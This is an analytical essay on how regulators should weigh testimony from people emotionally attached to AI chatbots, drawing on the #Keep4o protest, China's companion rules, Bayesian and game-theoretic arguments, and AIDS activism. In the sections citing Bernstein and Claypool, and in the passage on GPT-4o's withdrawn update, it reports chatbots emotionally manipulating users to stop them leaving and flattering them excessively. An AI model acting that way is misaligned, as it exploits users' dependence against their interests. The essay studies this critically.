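# How Regulators Should Weigh Testimony from Emotionally Attached AI Users

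## Attached AI users and the consultations they enter

Before making a rule, a government often holds a consultation, which is any formal process in which a public body invites outside views before it decides. A ministry may publish a draft and take written comments for a few weeks, or a legislative committee may hold a hearing and call witnesses. The responses can include arguments, data, and testimony, which is a first-person account offered as evidence.

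Some people form strong emotional bonds with chatbots, and they protest and write to officials when a company or government moves to change or remove the chatbot. An attached user is someone whose emotional bond with a product gives them a personal stake in how the state regulates it, whether or not they also have a financial one. The product is often a companion chatbot, an AI system designed or used for lasting friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are designed as companions, but many people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, Dominique Greene-Sanders notes that the public may not clearly distinguish the two, and that much of the evidence on their effects comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves.

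Officials will probably hear more from these users. US state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) on the Virginia legislature's website. The report also cites a Pew survey that found about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots.

People disagree about how far a public body should trust testimony from attached users. Some would discount it, as they would testimony from a witness with money at stake. Others would give it extra weight because attached users have lived experience of what the state wants to regulate. A third view is that officials should ignore who is writing and judge only the arguments. The choice is awkward because the people who know a chatbot best from daily use often have the most to lose from a rule against it. Two episodes, one American and one Chinese, show who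 these people are and how they reach public bodies.

### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o movement

OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, and it stayed the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Protests spread on X within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it did so because some paying subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

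The reprieve lasted six months. In late October 2025, according to a case file by the #Keep4o Community (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on camera that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o" and promised plenty of notice if that changed. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later, and it did. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

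The #keep4o movement disputes what the 0.1% figure means. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, argues that OpenAI divided by some 800 million users, most of them on free accounts that could not select GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say what it had divided by. If it was 800 million, 0.1% is 800,000 people, which is compatible with the "hundreds of thousands" of paying subscribers the movement cites, so an official could accept both figures. Neither is the share of people who still chose GPT-4o among those who could, which would better measure how much paying customers valued it.

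The movement also sought help outside OpenAI. One petition to keep the model passed 20,000 signatures. Xing Ying's smaller petition, *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, had 1,233 signers and called on the UN, the EU and UNESCO, among others, to support a fund for old AI models at an estimated $500 million to $1 billion a year. In their press release, the protesters asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving its customers. Two community researchers prepared a user survey, the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, for the justice departments of California and Delaware. The choice of states makes sense because their attorneys general were already reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In September 2025 they told its board to improve safety, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety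 by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) records.

The community made these appeals on its own initiative, to bodies that enforce the law or oversee its enforcement. Strictly speaking, they were not replies to a consultation, but an official who reads such a letter must also decide how much to believe.

The United Nations invited governments, organisations and individuals to send written submissions to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The UN accepted submissions until 30 April, and received and published 1,532. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society was the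 largest group of contributors, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

#Keep4o appears in that database, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum. The post's writer was campaigning to save another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is a sympathiser's account at second hand. It describes a submission under the name Exybris, which argues that AI policy favours people with institutional backing, technical credentials and connections, and so undervalues those who speak from first-hand use. The complaint is about who gets a hearing, and a UN forum is a reasonable place to make it. As a way to get GPT-4o back it had little chance. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum and ends in a summary by its co-chairs, and the four areas of emerging agreement that the 2026 co-chairs listed do not include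 the retirement of models.

The closest study of the protesters is Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai, at Syracuse University, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes. About 27% of the posts (402) expressed relational attachment, describing the model as a friend or companion. About 13% (192) expressed practical dependence, such as one from a creative worker who called the loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence (93) also expressed attachment. Some 59% of all posts matched none of the ten themes.

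These percentages are shares of posts, and a few prolific accounts can shift them considerably, so the 27% is not an estimate of how many GPT-4o users, or even how many protesters, felt attached. Lai also points out that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. The study does establish that both motives were present and that the same people often expressed both.

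Lai then tested whether how people described their loss was associated with how they protested. A word-matching program scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and flagged posts that mentioned rights, consent or a voice in decisions. Descriptions of lost choice and mentions of rights tended to appear together. In the methods section, Lai treats this as an association because a snapshot of posts cannot show causation, but in the abstract Lai makes the stronger claim that the loss of choice was "a key catalyst".

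The movement goes further in its press release, claiming that Lai's analysis "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable, and that the removal of GPT-4o sets off a "neurological" bereavement. Lai analysed the wording of posts and took no neurological measurements. An official who knew the study only from the press release, which asks regulators to act, would be badly misinformed about it. The protesters' objection to the 0.1% figure, in the same document, is fair.

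### China's rules on companion services

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies published rules for companion services, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The rules came into force on 15 July. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers may not induce emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual relative or partner. They must remind users to reflect on their use after two continuous hours, and step in when someone shows extreme distress. Users gain the right to copy or delete their chat histories. The rules also set requirements for notice before a service ends and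 for channels of appeal.

Several large platforms then withdrew their companions. On 15 July Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao ended features for building custom characters, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Qwen shut its characters down at once. Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users by June, gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app. A third service, Yuanbao, also announced a suspension. Other companion services adjusted and stayed open.

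Journalists at Sixth Tone present the closures as a result of the rules. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, treating users' explanations as interpretations that do not show that the Measures caused any particular platform's decision. The Measures did not prescribe any single way of withdrawing a service, and the platforms differed in what they removed, how much notice they gave and whether users could save their histories. The same caution applies to testimony generally. A user who writes that the government killed her companion is partly making a claim about a company's internal reasoning, which she could not observe.

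Yuan and colleagues studied RedNote, a Chinese platform for pictures, video and personal posts with around 400 million monthly users. They searched for public discussions between 10 April and 10 August 2026, used a language model to screen out irrelevant posts, checked that screening against human judgements, and closely analysed 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They aimed to understand what people meant, so they did not measure how common any view was.

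Attached users mourned their companions, but they also reasoned about regulation. Some kept their conversation records and found that the records did not bring back the companion they knew. Others rebuilt the character elsewhere. Many of the discussions were about who was to blame, and users compared the text of the rules with what each platform had done. Some argued that if one service could stay open, another's closure was a choice. Others answered that the services differed in their safeguards and functions, so the comparison proved less than it seemed to. That is a competent argument about regulatory design, and a regulator could learn from it regardless of how the people making it felt.

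The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 27 December 2025, and users could comment on it until 25 January 2026. But the platforms had not yet announced any closures, and a person happily talking to a character on Doubao had little reason to read a draft regulation. The RedNote discussions date from after the comment period had ended and the final text had come out.

Two users who spoke to Sixth Tone show how mixed such accounts can be. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, at times talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day. She said that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, modelled her character on a former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. It became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the feature was shut down, she grieved, joined a rights-protection group, and said that she would be "very willing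 to pay" to have it back. If Chen wrote to a regulator, her letter could contain some of the best evidence for the rule while asking for its repeal.

### Five kinds of claim in one letter

It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a letter as a whole is reliable. Here is an invented one, to a legislator whose bill would restrict companion chatbots:

> I have talked to my companion most evenings for a year. I used to lie awake until three, and now I sleep through. The chatbot did that, because nothing else I tried had worked. If your bill takes it away I will relapse. I want to keep it. And you wrote all this without asking a single one of us.

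"Now I sleep through" is a **report of experience**, and the writer is the best witness to her own sleep. An official might wonder whether she remembers it accurately, and a sleep diary or watch log would help, but there is usually no reason to doubt the basic report. Even many such letters cannot show how often this happens, because people who slept worse and gave up on the chatbot have little reason to write in about the bill.

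The writer has much less of an advantage in judging a **causal claim** such as "the chatbot did that." People tend to try a remedy when they are at their worst, and bad spells often pass by themselves. Something else in her life, such as her job, may also have changed. Finding out what the chatbot contributed requires comparing people who had it with similar people who did not, ideally with random assignment. The #keep4o press release includes a caregiver who had suffered from irritable bowel syndrome for five years until, "after two weeks with 4o, symptoms disappeared completely." The symptoms may have disappeared exactly then, and the model may still have had nothing to do with it. If many people independently reported the same thing, that would be a good reason to run a trial.

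Real testimony often uses one verb to claim both that a user's life improved and that the model caused the improvement. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition on Change.org, credits the model with having "turned nights of crying into mornings of writing". A careful reader has to separate the improvement, which the signatories can vouch for, from the model's role in it, which they infer.

A user who writes "I will relapse" is making a forecast. Her statement is good evidence that she is afraid now, but whether she is right depends on what happens to people like her after they lose a companion, which researchers can find out. The retirement of GPT-4o and the closures in China both left large groups of such people to study. Comparing Qwen's immediate shutdown with Doubao's three-month grace period might help separate the harm of losing a companion from the harm of losing it overnight, if researchers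 allowed for other differences between the two groups of users. A forecast also depends on what the rule would do. A bill that requires a reminder every two hours does not take the chatbot away, so a forecast that assumes it does would not apply to that bill.

A letter saying "I want to keep it" is close to conclusive evidence of the writer's own **preference**. To learn how many people share it, an official needs a representative survey or usage figures with a clear denominator, which is why the dispute over the 0.1% matters. Chen wanted her character back and also described her use of it as an addiction. Both statements can be sincere. Deciding which should guide policy is harder, because it requires a judgement about how far the state should protect people from their own wishes, and more data on what users want cannot settle that.

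"Without asking a single one of us" is a complaint about fairness, and such complaints are a large part of what these users have to say. In the #Keep4o Community's own analysis of 61,846 posts, done with the help of a language model, 44% of the posts with a clear theme were mainly about the company's power and its decisions to retire models. The factual part of such a complaint is the easiest thing in the letter to check, and the writer's feelings don't affect the answer. Regulators can find out whether the legislature held a hearing, and OpenAI's notice and the recording of Altman's promise are both dated. Whether fifteen days counts as "plenty of notice" and whether a company owes its customers a say are questions of principle, and an attached user's argument about them should be judged on its reasons. A Chinese user who wrote the same sentence would be wrong, since the draft was open for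 comment for about a month, but she could still fairly object that the platforms announced their closures only after the comment period had ended.

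## The case for discounting attached users

The woman who wrote to her legislator about her sleep may be honest, but people who would discount her letter say she might have written the same one if she were mistaken. They argue that people who love a chatbot write in about it far more often than people who tried it and drifted away, so the letters come from an unrepresentative group. The writers also stand to lose something, which gives them a reason to put their case strongly and overlook other explanations. The chatbot may have created the wish to keep it, through flattery and pleas not to leave, and the company that sells it profits if the letters succeed. On this view, an official who took such letters at face value would be letting a company's design choices influence how strictly the state regulates that company.

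On this argument, an official can still consider the letters, but they should change her mind less than similar letters from people with no attachment would. She can use probability theory to work out how much less.

### How far a letter should move an official

The likelihood ratio of a piece of testimony is how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 1,000 people began sleeping better after they took up a chatbot, and the chatbot was the cause for 300 of them. Before reading any letter, an official should think it 30% likely that the chatbot helped a given person. Suppose also that these people judge causes fairly well, so that 80% of the 300 whom the chatbot helped credit it, and only 20% of the other 700 do. That makes 240 correct letters and 140 mistaken ones, so a letter crediting the chatbot is right about 63% of the time. The likelihood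 ratio is 80 to 20, or 4.

Now suppose that all 1,000 are devoted to their chatbots, and that 90% of those who were helped credit the chatbot, along with 75% of those who were not. The ratio falls to 1.2. The official receives 270 correct letters and 525 mistaken ones, so reading a heartfelt letter raises the probability that the chatbot helped its writer only from 30% to 34%. The mistaken writers are sincere, but they would have credited the chatbot whether or not it helped, so she learns little from their letters.

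The shortcut is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio. Odds of 30 to 70, multiplied by 4, become 120 to 70, a probability of 63%. Multiplied by 1.2, they become 36 to 70, or 34%. These rates are illustrative, and chatbot trials can partly test whether attachment brings the ratio that close to 1.

The number of letters or signatures supporting a model is also weak evidence of how many users it helped. If GPT-4o had been good for only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million users, that would still be 800,000 people, forty times the 20,000 who signed the petition to keep it.

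Weak testimony can add up if the witnesses are independent. If ten people testified to the same fact, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the ratios would multiply to about 6, and a belief of 30% would rise to about 73%. But members of an online community read each other's posts and pick up each other's explanations, so ten letters that repeat one story from a forum may provide little more evidence than one.

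An admission that hurts the writer's own case is strong evidence. Chen wanted her AI character back, so she had a strong reason to leave out that it had become an addiction, and she is unlikely to have said so if it were false. An official who discounts her praise because of her stake should, for the same reason, give her admission extra weight.

### What a witness with a stake can convey

So far we have considered writers who are sincere. Economists have mostly studied a harder case, in which an informant chooses her words to get the outcome she wants and the listener knows it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what such an informant can still convey when nobody can check her statements and she faces no penalty for lying.

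Suppose a chatbot's benefit to a user is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only she knows the figure. The official wants a rule as permissive as the benefit justifies, and the user wants one 10 points more permissive. If the official believed precise figures, a user with a benefit of 50 would report 60. The official would learn to subtract 10, the user would add more, and precise figures would soon be uninformative.

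The official can still believe a vague report. The user can say "small", meaning below 30, or "large", meaning above 30, and the official responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A user whose benefit is exactly 30 would like a rule of 40, which is equally far from both responses, so she gains nothing by switching words. Below 30 she prefers the response to "small", and above 30 the response to "large", so she has no reason to lie. A user who wanted only 2 points more than the official could credibly distinguish five ranges, but the official could learn nothing from one who wanted 25 points more.

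This supports a partial discount. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under certain assumptions, a listener does better when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's own. An attached user's interests usually partly overlap with the official's, since she would not want a chatbot that was ruining her health. The official should therefore expect to learn roughly how much the chatbot matters to her, but should not put much trust in finer distinctions.

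Most people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) models informants who share this dislike and finds that they still inflate their claims. An official who expects this can adjust for it, except at the top of the scale, where the strongest claims bunch together. If everyone a chatbot helped a good deal writes that it saved their life, the official cannot tell whose lives it actually saved.

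Exaggeration gets worse as a consultation grows. If only two people reply, one who exaggerates wildly may push the rule further than she wanted. Among ten thousand, her answer barely changes the result, so she runs little risk of overshooting. In his model of public consultation, Kawamura found that yes-or-no questions work well despite this incentive to exaggerate, because nobody can exaggerate a yes. "Would you accept a reminder every two hours?" is therefore a safer question for attached users than "How much would this rule harm you, from 0 to 10?"

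An official can learn more from interested witnesses when they can supply proof. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered informants who can withhold information but cannot fake it. Suppose users can send in sleep records from a watch. The user with the best record sends hers. The official then assumes that everyone who sent nothing slept worse, which gives the user with the next best record a reason to send hers too, and so on. An official who knows what evidence exists and what each side wants may need no opposing witness, because she can assume the worst about anything withheld. Rival witnesses can't generally make up for an official's naivety or poor information, although they can help a great deal if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

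This argument is weaker for companion chatbots, for two reasons. First, a user may withhold her chat logs because they are intimate and painful to disclose, so her silence is poor evidence that they contain something damaging. Second, rival witnesses help only with facts that at least one of them wants known. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some informant wants it to come out. Attached users want officials to hear that chatbots help, and bereaved parents, some of whom have testified to the US Senate, want them to hear that chatbots can kill. If the truth is that a chatbot does most users a little good and a few users serious harm, neither group nor the company has much reason to say so.

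### A wish the product may have made

Public-health advocates also question how attached users came to have a stake in the outcome. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that companies deliberately design companion chatbots to create emotional dependence. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) describes two main techniques. Companies make the bot seem human, with a voice, a memory and a backstory, and they make it flatter the user constantly. When a user tried to leave, one bot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Bernstein wants regulators to make manufacturers withdraw such bots until they are safe, as with faulty cars or medicines. Her most urgent proposals concern children, but she also cites adults' distress when companies altered their companions as a reason to act early, before more people come to depend on the bots.

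Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a US consumer group, treats the distress in a similar way. In *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), he compares it to withdrawal from opioids, alcohol or tobacco. He cites a Harvard Business School study of 1,200 interactions on six companion apps, in which the bots responded to a goodbye with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time. Claypool writes that studies showing some benefit should not be "dismissed outright", but he argues that relief from loneliness is a poor measure of success. Loneliness prompts people to seek company, so a chatbot that soothes it may leave them more isolated. On this view, a user's report that she feels less lonely may be true even if the chatbot is harming her.

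Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, spoke most bluntly, at a webinar that Brookings published as *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026). Asked about users who push back when a company changes a chatbot, she said the pushback "just comes because people are already addicted". She was talking mainly about young people, and had earlier granted that there must be something good about the bots, since so many people use them.

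Gerke's inference is as weak as the users' letters when judged by the likelihood ratio. Addicted people would protest at losing a chatbot, but so would people who had lost something good for them, such as a tool they relied on for work. If protest is about equally likely either way, it is little evidence of addiction. Better evidence would come from users who want to stop and cannot, or from admissions like Chen's.

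The advocates also rely on the kind of testimony a sceptic would discount. Bernstein's source for adults' distress is the Replika forum on Reddit, and Claypool also quotes complaints from Reddit. People who post there are as self-selected as people who write to a legislature, so the posts show that some users suffered badly, but not how many.

Bernstein, Gerke and Claypool argue about how to regulate chatbots, so someone who wants officials to discount users' letters has to add their own premise that when a company designs a product to make people want it, their wanting it is poor evidence that it does them good.

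According to Claypool, AI firms frequently respond to users' distress by rolling back safety features. After Italian authorities began investigating Replika over alleged harms to children, its maker disabled intimate conversation. Some users grieved so severely that others posted suicide hotline numbers on the forum, and the company restored erotic roleplay for some users. Their pain was real, but it also gave the company a reason to bring back a feature that made money. Bernstein adds that a company acting alone has little incentive to build a less addictive bot, because it would lose users to its competitors.

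Whether a user's testimony helps the company depends on what the user is asking for. A letter against a ban on companion chatbots helps the companies that sell them, but the #Keep4o protesters wanted the authorities to investigate OpenAI. An official would be wrong to discount their complaint as serving the company. When a company does gain from a user's claim, that does not make the claim false, but it gives the company a motive to shape what users feel and, sometimes, what they write.

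### Adaptive preferences and the charge of paternalism

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people shape it to fit bad circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fox of the fable as his model. The fox cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He stops wanting them without choosing to or noticing the change, because wanting them was painful. Elster contrasted this with learning, in which a person tries both options and comes to prefer one. He suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while learned ones tend to last.

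Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described women in rural India who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet did not regard their situation as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. She concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to justice, and proposed judging a society by what its members are able to do and be, which includes being able to form ties with other people. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), used a narrower test, under which a preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after reflection and under better conditions. Khader also insisted that people with such preferences can still reason about their lives, so an outsider who suspects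 one should talk it over with them.

A man whose marriage ended badly and whose friends stopped calling might write to oppose a chatbot ban, saying that he now prefers his chatbot to people. His preference resembles that of the fox who called the grapes sour, since he decided that people were not worth the trouble after losing them. But the fox never tasted the grapes, whereas he has known both people and chatbots. Elster would test the preference by seeing what he chose once good company was within reach, which regulators cannot learn from his letter. By Nussbaum's standard he lacks something important, a real chance of friendship, but a ban would not provide it. Khader's answer would depend on how he uses the chatbot. An hour each evening, alongside a job and visits to his sister, is compatible with flourishing, but five hours a day that leave no time for anyone else may not be.

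So even if his preference is adaptive, the case for overruling it is incomplete, because taking the chatbot away would leave him with the same people who let him down.

A more basic objection is that every preference has causes. Economists had a similar argument about advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that a want cannot be urgent if the producer who satisfies it also created it. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn to want nearly everything beyond food, shelter and sex, including literature, and that these things are no less valuable for it. If an official discounts the lonely man's wish because loneliness shaped it, she should also discount the wish of a man who likes the pub because his friends and the breweries taught him to. If she discounts only the wish she finds sad, she is being paternalistic and presenting her own taste as a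 judgement about evidence.

Bernstein answers the charge of paternalism by placing chatbot rules in the tradition of drug and car safety, which puts the burden on the manufacturer. That is a good answer for rules that protect children, but it is less convincing for adults who understand how the product works and want it anyway. It also doesn't help officials decide how to weigh those adults' testimony.

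A better reply to Hayek is to ask whether the process that created a preference responds to how good the thing is for the person. A widow may prefer her dog to people because people have let her down. But she probably wouldn't have grown fond of a dog that bit her, so her fondness is some evidence that the dog does her good. If a company tunes a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot pleads with them when they try to leave, they may come to want it whether or not it does them good. Their wanting it would then be almost no evidence that it benefits them. Slot machines would do badly on the same test, and a plain chatbot that lets people go when they say goodbye would do better. An official could therefore ask each company what its chatbot does when a user tries to leave, and use the answer to help decide how much weight to give its users' wish to keep it.

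## The case for giving attached users more weight

If a chatbot pleads with people not to leave, officials have reason to doubt their wish to keep it. But attached users also report what the product did on a particular day, what it was like to lose it, and how the company treated them when they complained. People who would give this testimony extra weight say that attached users notice effects nobody else records, that they bear the consequences of the decision, and that officials tend to dismiss them because of who they are.

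If a state bans companion chatbots, the people who talk to one every evening lose the most, which is a good reason for officials to ask them first and count their loss. But having a lot to lose does not make anyone better informed. A tenant facing eviction deserves a hearing, but she may still be wrong about why rents are rising. The case for believing attached users more has to rest on what they notice and how others treat them.

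### What daily users notice

Lived experience is knowledge gained by going through the thing that officials want to regulate. In late September 2025, #Keep4o users noticed from the way ChatGPT talked to them that it was answering some of their messages with a different model from the one they had chosen. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching, which could happen partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. Someone who used ChatGPT twice a month would probably have missed the change, so in this case attachment made people better observers.

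Attachment did not make these users equally good judges of the company's conduct. The #keep4o movement says OpenAI switched models silently and did not disclose the substitute. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* records that OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to another model, whatever the user had selected. That general announcement did not notify users inside the conversation, so the complaint is still partly valid. But an official who read only the movement's press release would think OpenAI had been more secretive than it was.

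Chinese users learned about problems with the right to copy chat histories that are hard to see from the text of a rule. Yuan and colleagues found that one user who had rebuilt a lost companion in a new service told others on RedNote that it began to mention events that had never happened. Another user, advised to run a companion at home, replied, "I do not have a computer". A regulator who thinks a right to copy data protects people from losing a companion should know about both problems.

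### Unfair disbelief and justified doubt

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener believes a speaker less than he deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person he is. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man accused of rape, although his disabled left arm makes the charge very hard to believe.

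Fricker distinguished honest mistakes about a speaker's credibility from injustices. A careful listener may wrongly take a shy man for a liar because he looks away and hesitates, but her mistake is honest because those signs often do go with lying. Fricker held that a listener who suspects herself of prejudice should raise the speaker's credibility only to about where it would have been without the prejudice.

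That limits how much extra weight the argument can justify. Suppose a user's testimony deserves a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise an official's confidence in the user's claim from 30% to 63%. If the official pictures a lonely person talking to a machine and treats the ratio as 1.2, her confidence rises only to 34%. Correcting her prejudice would bring it to 63%, but Fricker's argument doesn't justify going higher.

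Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied the idea to medicine in *Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2014). They argued that health professionals can stereotype ill people as too emotional or confused to be reliable, and so miss what patients know about living with an illness. They did not ask doctors to accept whatever patients say. The stereotype is hard to get rid of because it fits some patients some of the time, and the stereotype of attached users as unreliable is hard to get rid of for the same reason.

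An official can separate the two by asking of each claim whether attachment would lead someone to make it even if it were false. Attachment could easily lead someone to say "the chatbot cured my insomnia", but it is very unlikely to lead someone to say falsely that "the company gave me fifteen days' notice", which anyone can check against a calendar. An official who ignores the second claim because its writer is grieving for a chatbot makes the mistake Fricker described. Doubt that remains after the evidence has come in, as it did with Robinson's jury, is also a bad sign.

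It is hard to say how often officials make this mistake with attached users, because the examples mostly come from elsewhere. The movement has documented mockery by OpenAI staff, one of whom advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day the model retired. Another wrote in November 2025 that he hoped the model "dies soon". These posts show contempt, which may lead to disbelief but is not the same as disbelief. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, the forum post about the UN submission, comes closer to Fricker's charge when it complains that ideas of what counts as "professional" or "rational" keep ordinary users out of AI policy. A preference for credentials is reasonable when the question is whether chatbots cause depression, but much less so when it is whether ChatGPT changed last week.

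Researchers can also be too quick to dismiss attached users, who can grieve for a model and still be right that its replacement is worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study comparing generations of GPT models, suggests reading the #keep4o protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a language model sorted 22,879 #keep4o posts that gave reasons. About 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the style and quality of GPT-4o's replies, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Of the posts that praised the replies, 42% also mentioned the relationship. One human researcher re-sorted 200 posts and agreed with a panel of models only moderately well on some of these categories, so the percentages are approximate. They still show that many people were grieving and assessing the product at once.

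### #Keep4o's answer to "unhealthy attachment"

In its press release, the #keep4o movement calls talk of unhealthy attachment a "harmful stigmatization" of what it regards as an accessibility aid, which neurodivergent people use to cope with daily life. It also argues that OpenAI marketed the model's warmth and encouraged users to bond with it, then treated that bond as unhealthy once it wanted to retire the model. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI system.

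The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is awkward for the people making it. If OpenAI "spent millions teaching us to trust this model", as they put it, then the company helped to create their wish to keep it, as the sceptics say. The movement also treats "the model flatters people" and "its users are deluded" as the same insult, but a model can flatter people without any of them being deluded. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

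As evidence that the attachment is healthy, the movement says 47% of the users it surveyed report that their therapists see their use of GPT-4o as positive. Later in the same document, the 47% applies only to "accessibility users". Both versions rely on patients' accounts of what their therapists think, which a researcher could check by asking the therapists.

The objection to stigma is common within the movement. It appears in 3,563 posts, about 13% of those that made any demand, though the sorting of demands has not yet been checked against human readers. About 38% of these posts also gave trust or the relationship as a reason to keep the model. So a good number of the writers were denying that attachment made them ill or wrong, without denying that they were attached.

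### How AIDS activists changed clinical trials

The best example of affected people changing how experts gathered evidence is the American AIDS activism of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which Epstein (1996) recounts in *Impure Science*. Many of the activists were gay men infected with HIV. In early 1989 doctors had one approved drug against HIV, AZT, which was toxic and helped only for a time. Researchers were testing others in controlled trials, which compare patients who get a new drug with patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment.

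Researchers liked to test a drug on people taking no other medicines, which could blur the result. But people with AIDS often took several medicines to stay alive. Researchers at one New York site screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Patients could have told them why the trial would not fill. Patients could also explain why participants broke trial rules, which investigators tended to blame on the patients themselves and activists tended to blame on poor explanations.

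In the summer of 1989 the New York branch of ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group, handed out its own research agenda at a conference in Montreal. Susan Ellenberg, the chief government statistician on the AIDS trials, wrote mostly dismayed comments in the margins of her copy, but she found many of the points sensible and showed the document to her colleagues. Statisticians had been making some of the same criticisms for years. She began inviting activists to their meetings. The following year, after protests that included one where police arrested 82 people, activists won seats on the committees that decided which trials to fund. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute behind the trials, said the activists had "probably a better feel for what a workable trial was than the investigators".

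Their ideas about running trials held up well. Statisticians agreed that the entry rules were needlessly narrow, and some researchers came to welcome the activists' help in recruiting patients. Activists had also argued at first that it was always wrong to give placebos to people with a fatal disease, but statisticians persuaded some of them otherwise. By 1991 Jim Eigo of ACT UP accepted placebos where a short trial could answer an important question.

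The record on faster drug approval is mixed. Activists pressed regulators to approve HIV drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, without waiting to count deaths. In the Concorde trial, British, Irish and French researchers gave AZT immediately to 877 infected people without symptoms, and withheld it from 872 others until they fell ill or, after a rule change, chose to start. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of the first group were alive, compared with 93% of the second. An American trial then tested AZT with a second drug, ddC, a combination that regulators had already approved on CD4 evidence. The combination also raised CD4 counts without a significant overall gain in survival or health. By 1994 some New York activists who had campaigned for fast approval were warning about its risks. Fast approval did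 better once researchers could measure the amount of virus in the blood. In late 1995 regulators gave fast approval to 3TC, which lowered that amount, and it became a standard part of the drug combinations that sharply cut AIDS deaths from 1996.

Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus in New York attacked a plan to test whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. They called it unethical and "bad science", partly because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of women. Results released in 1994 showed that more than a quarter of the babies whose mothers took a placebo had HIV, against 8% of those whose mothers took AZT. The results do not settle whether researchers were neglecting women's own health, but they show that the activists badly misjudged the science.

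The activists were more reliable on what it was like to be a patient in a trial than on which drugs worked. Two of them, Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington, made a similar point in 1992. They wrote that the activists' expertise in trials "came out of lived experience", and that most of them could not claim similar expertise in basic biology.

People with AIDS wanted to know if a drug was useless, so they could stop taking it and look for another. The comparison with chatbots is weak here, because attached users whose chatbots do them no good may prefer not to find out. The activists' great success was getting better trials, which could then prove them wrong. The equivalent for chatbots would be to ask attached users to help design the studies. For example, a trial that gives newcomers a companion for four weeks cannot show what happens to someone who loses one after two years, and attached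 users would quickly point that out.

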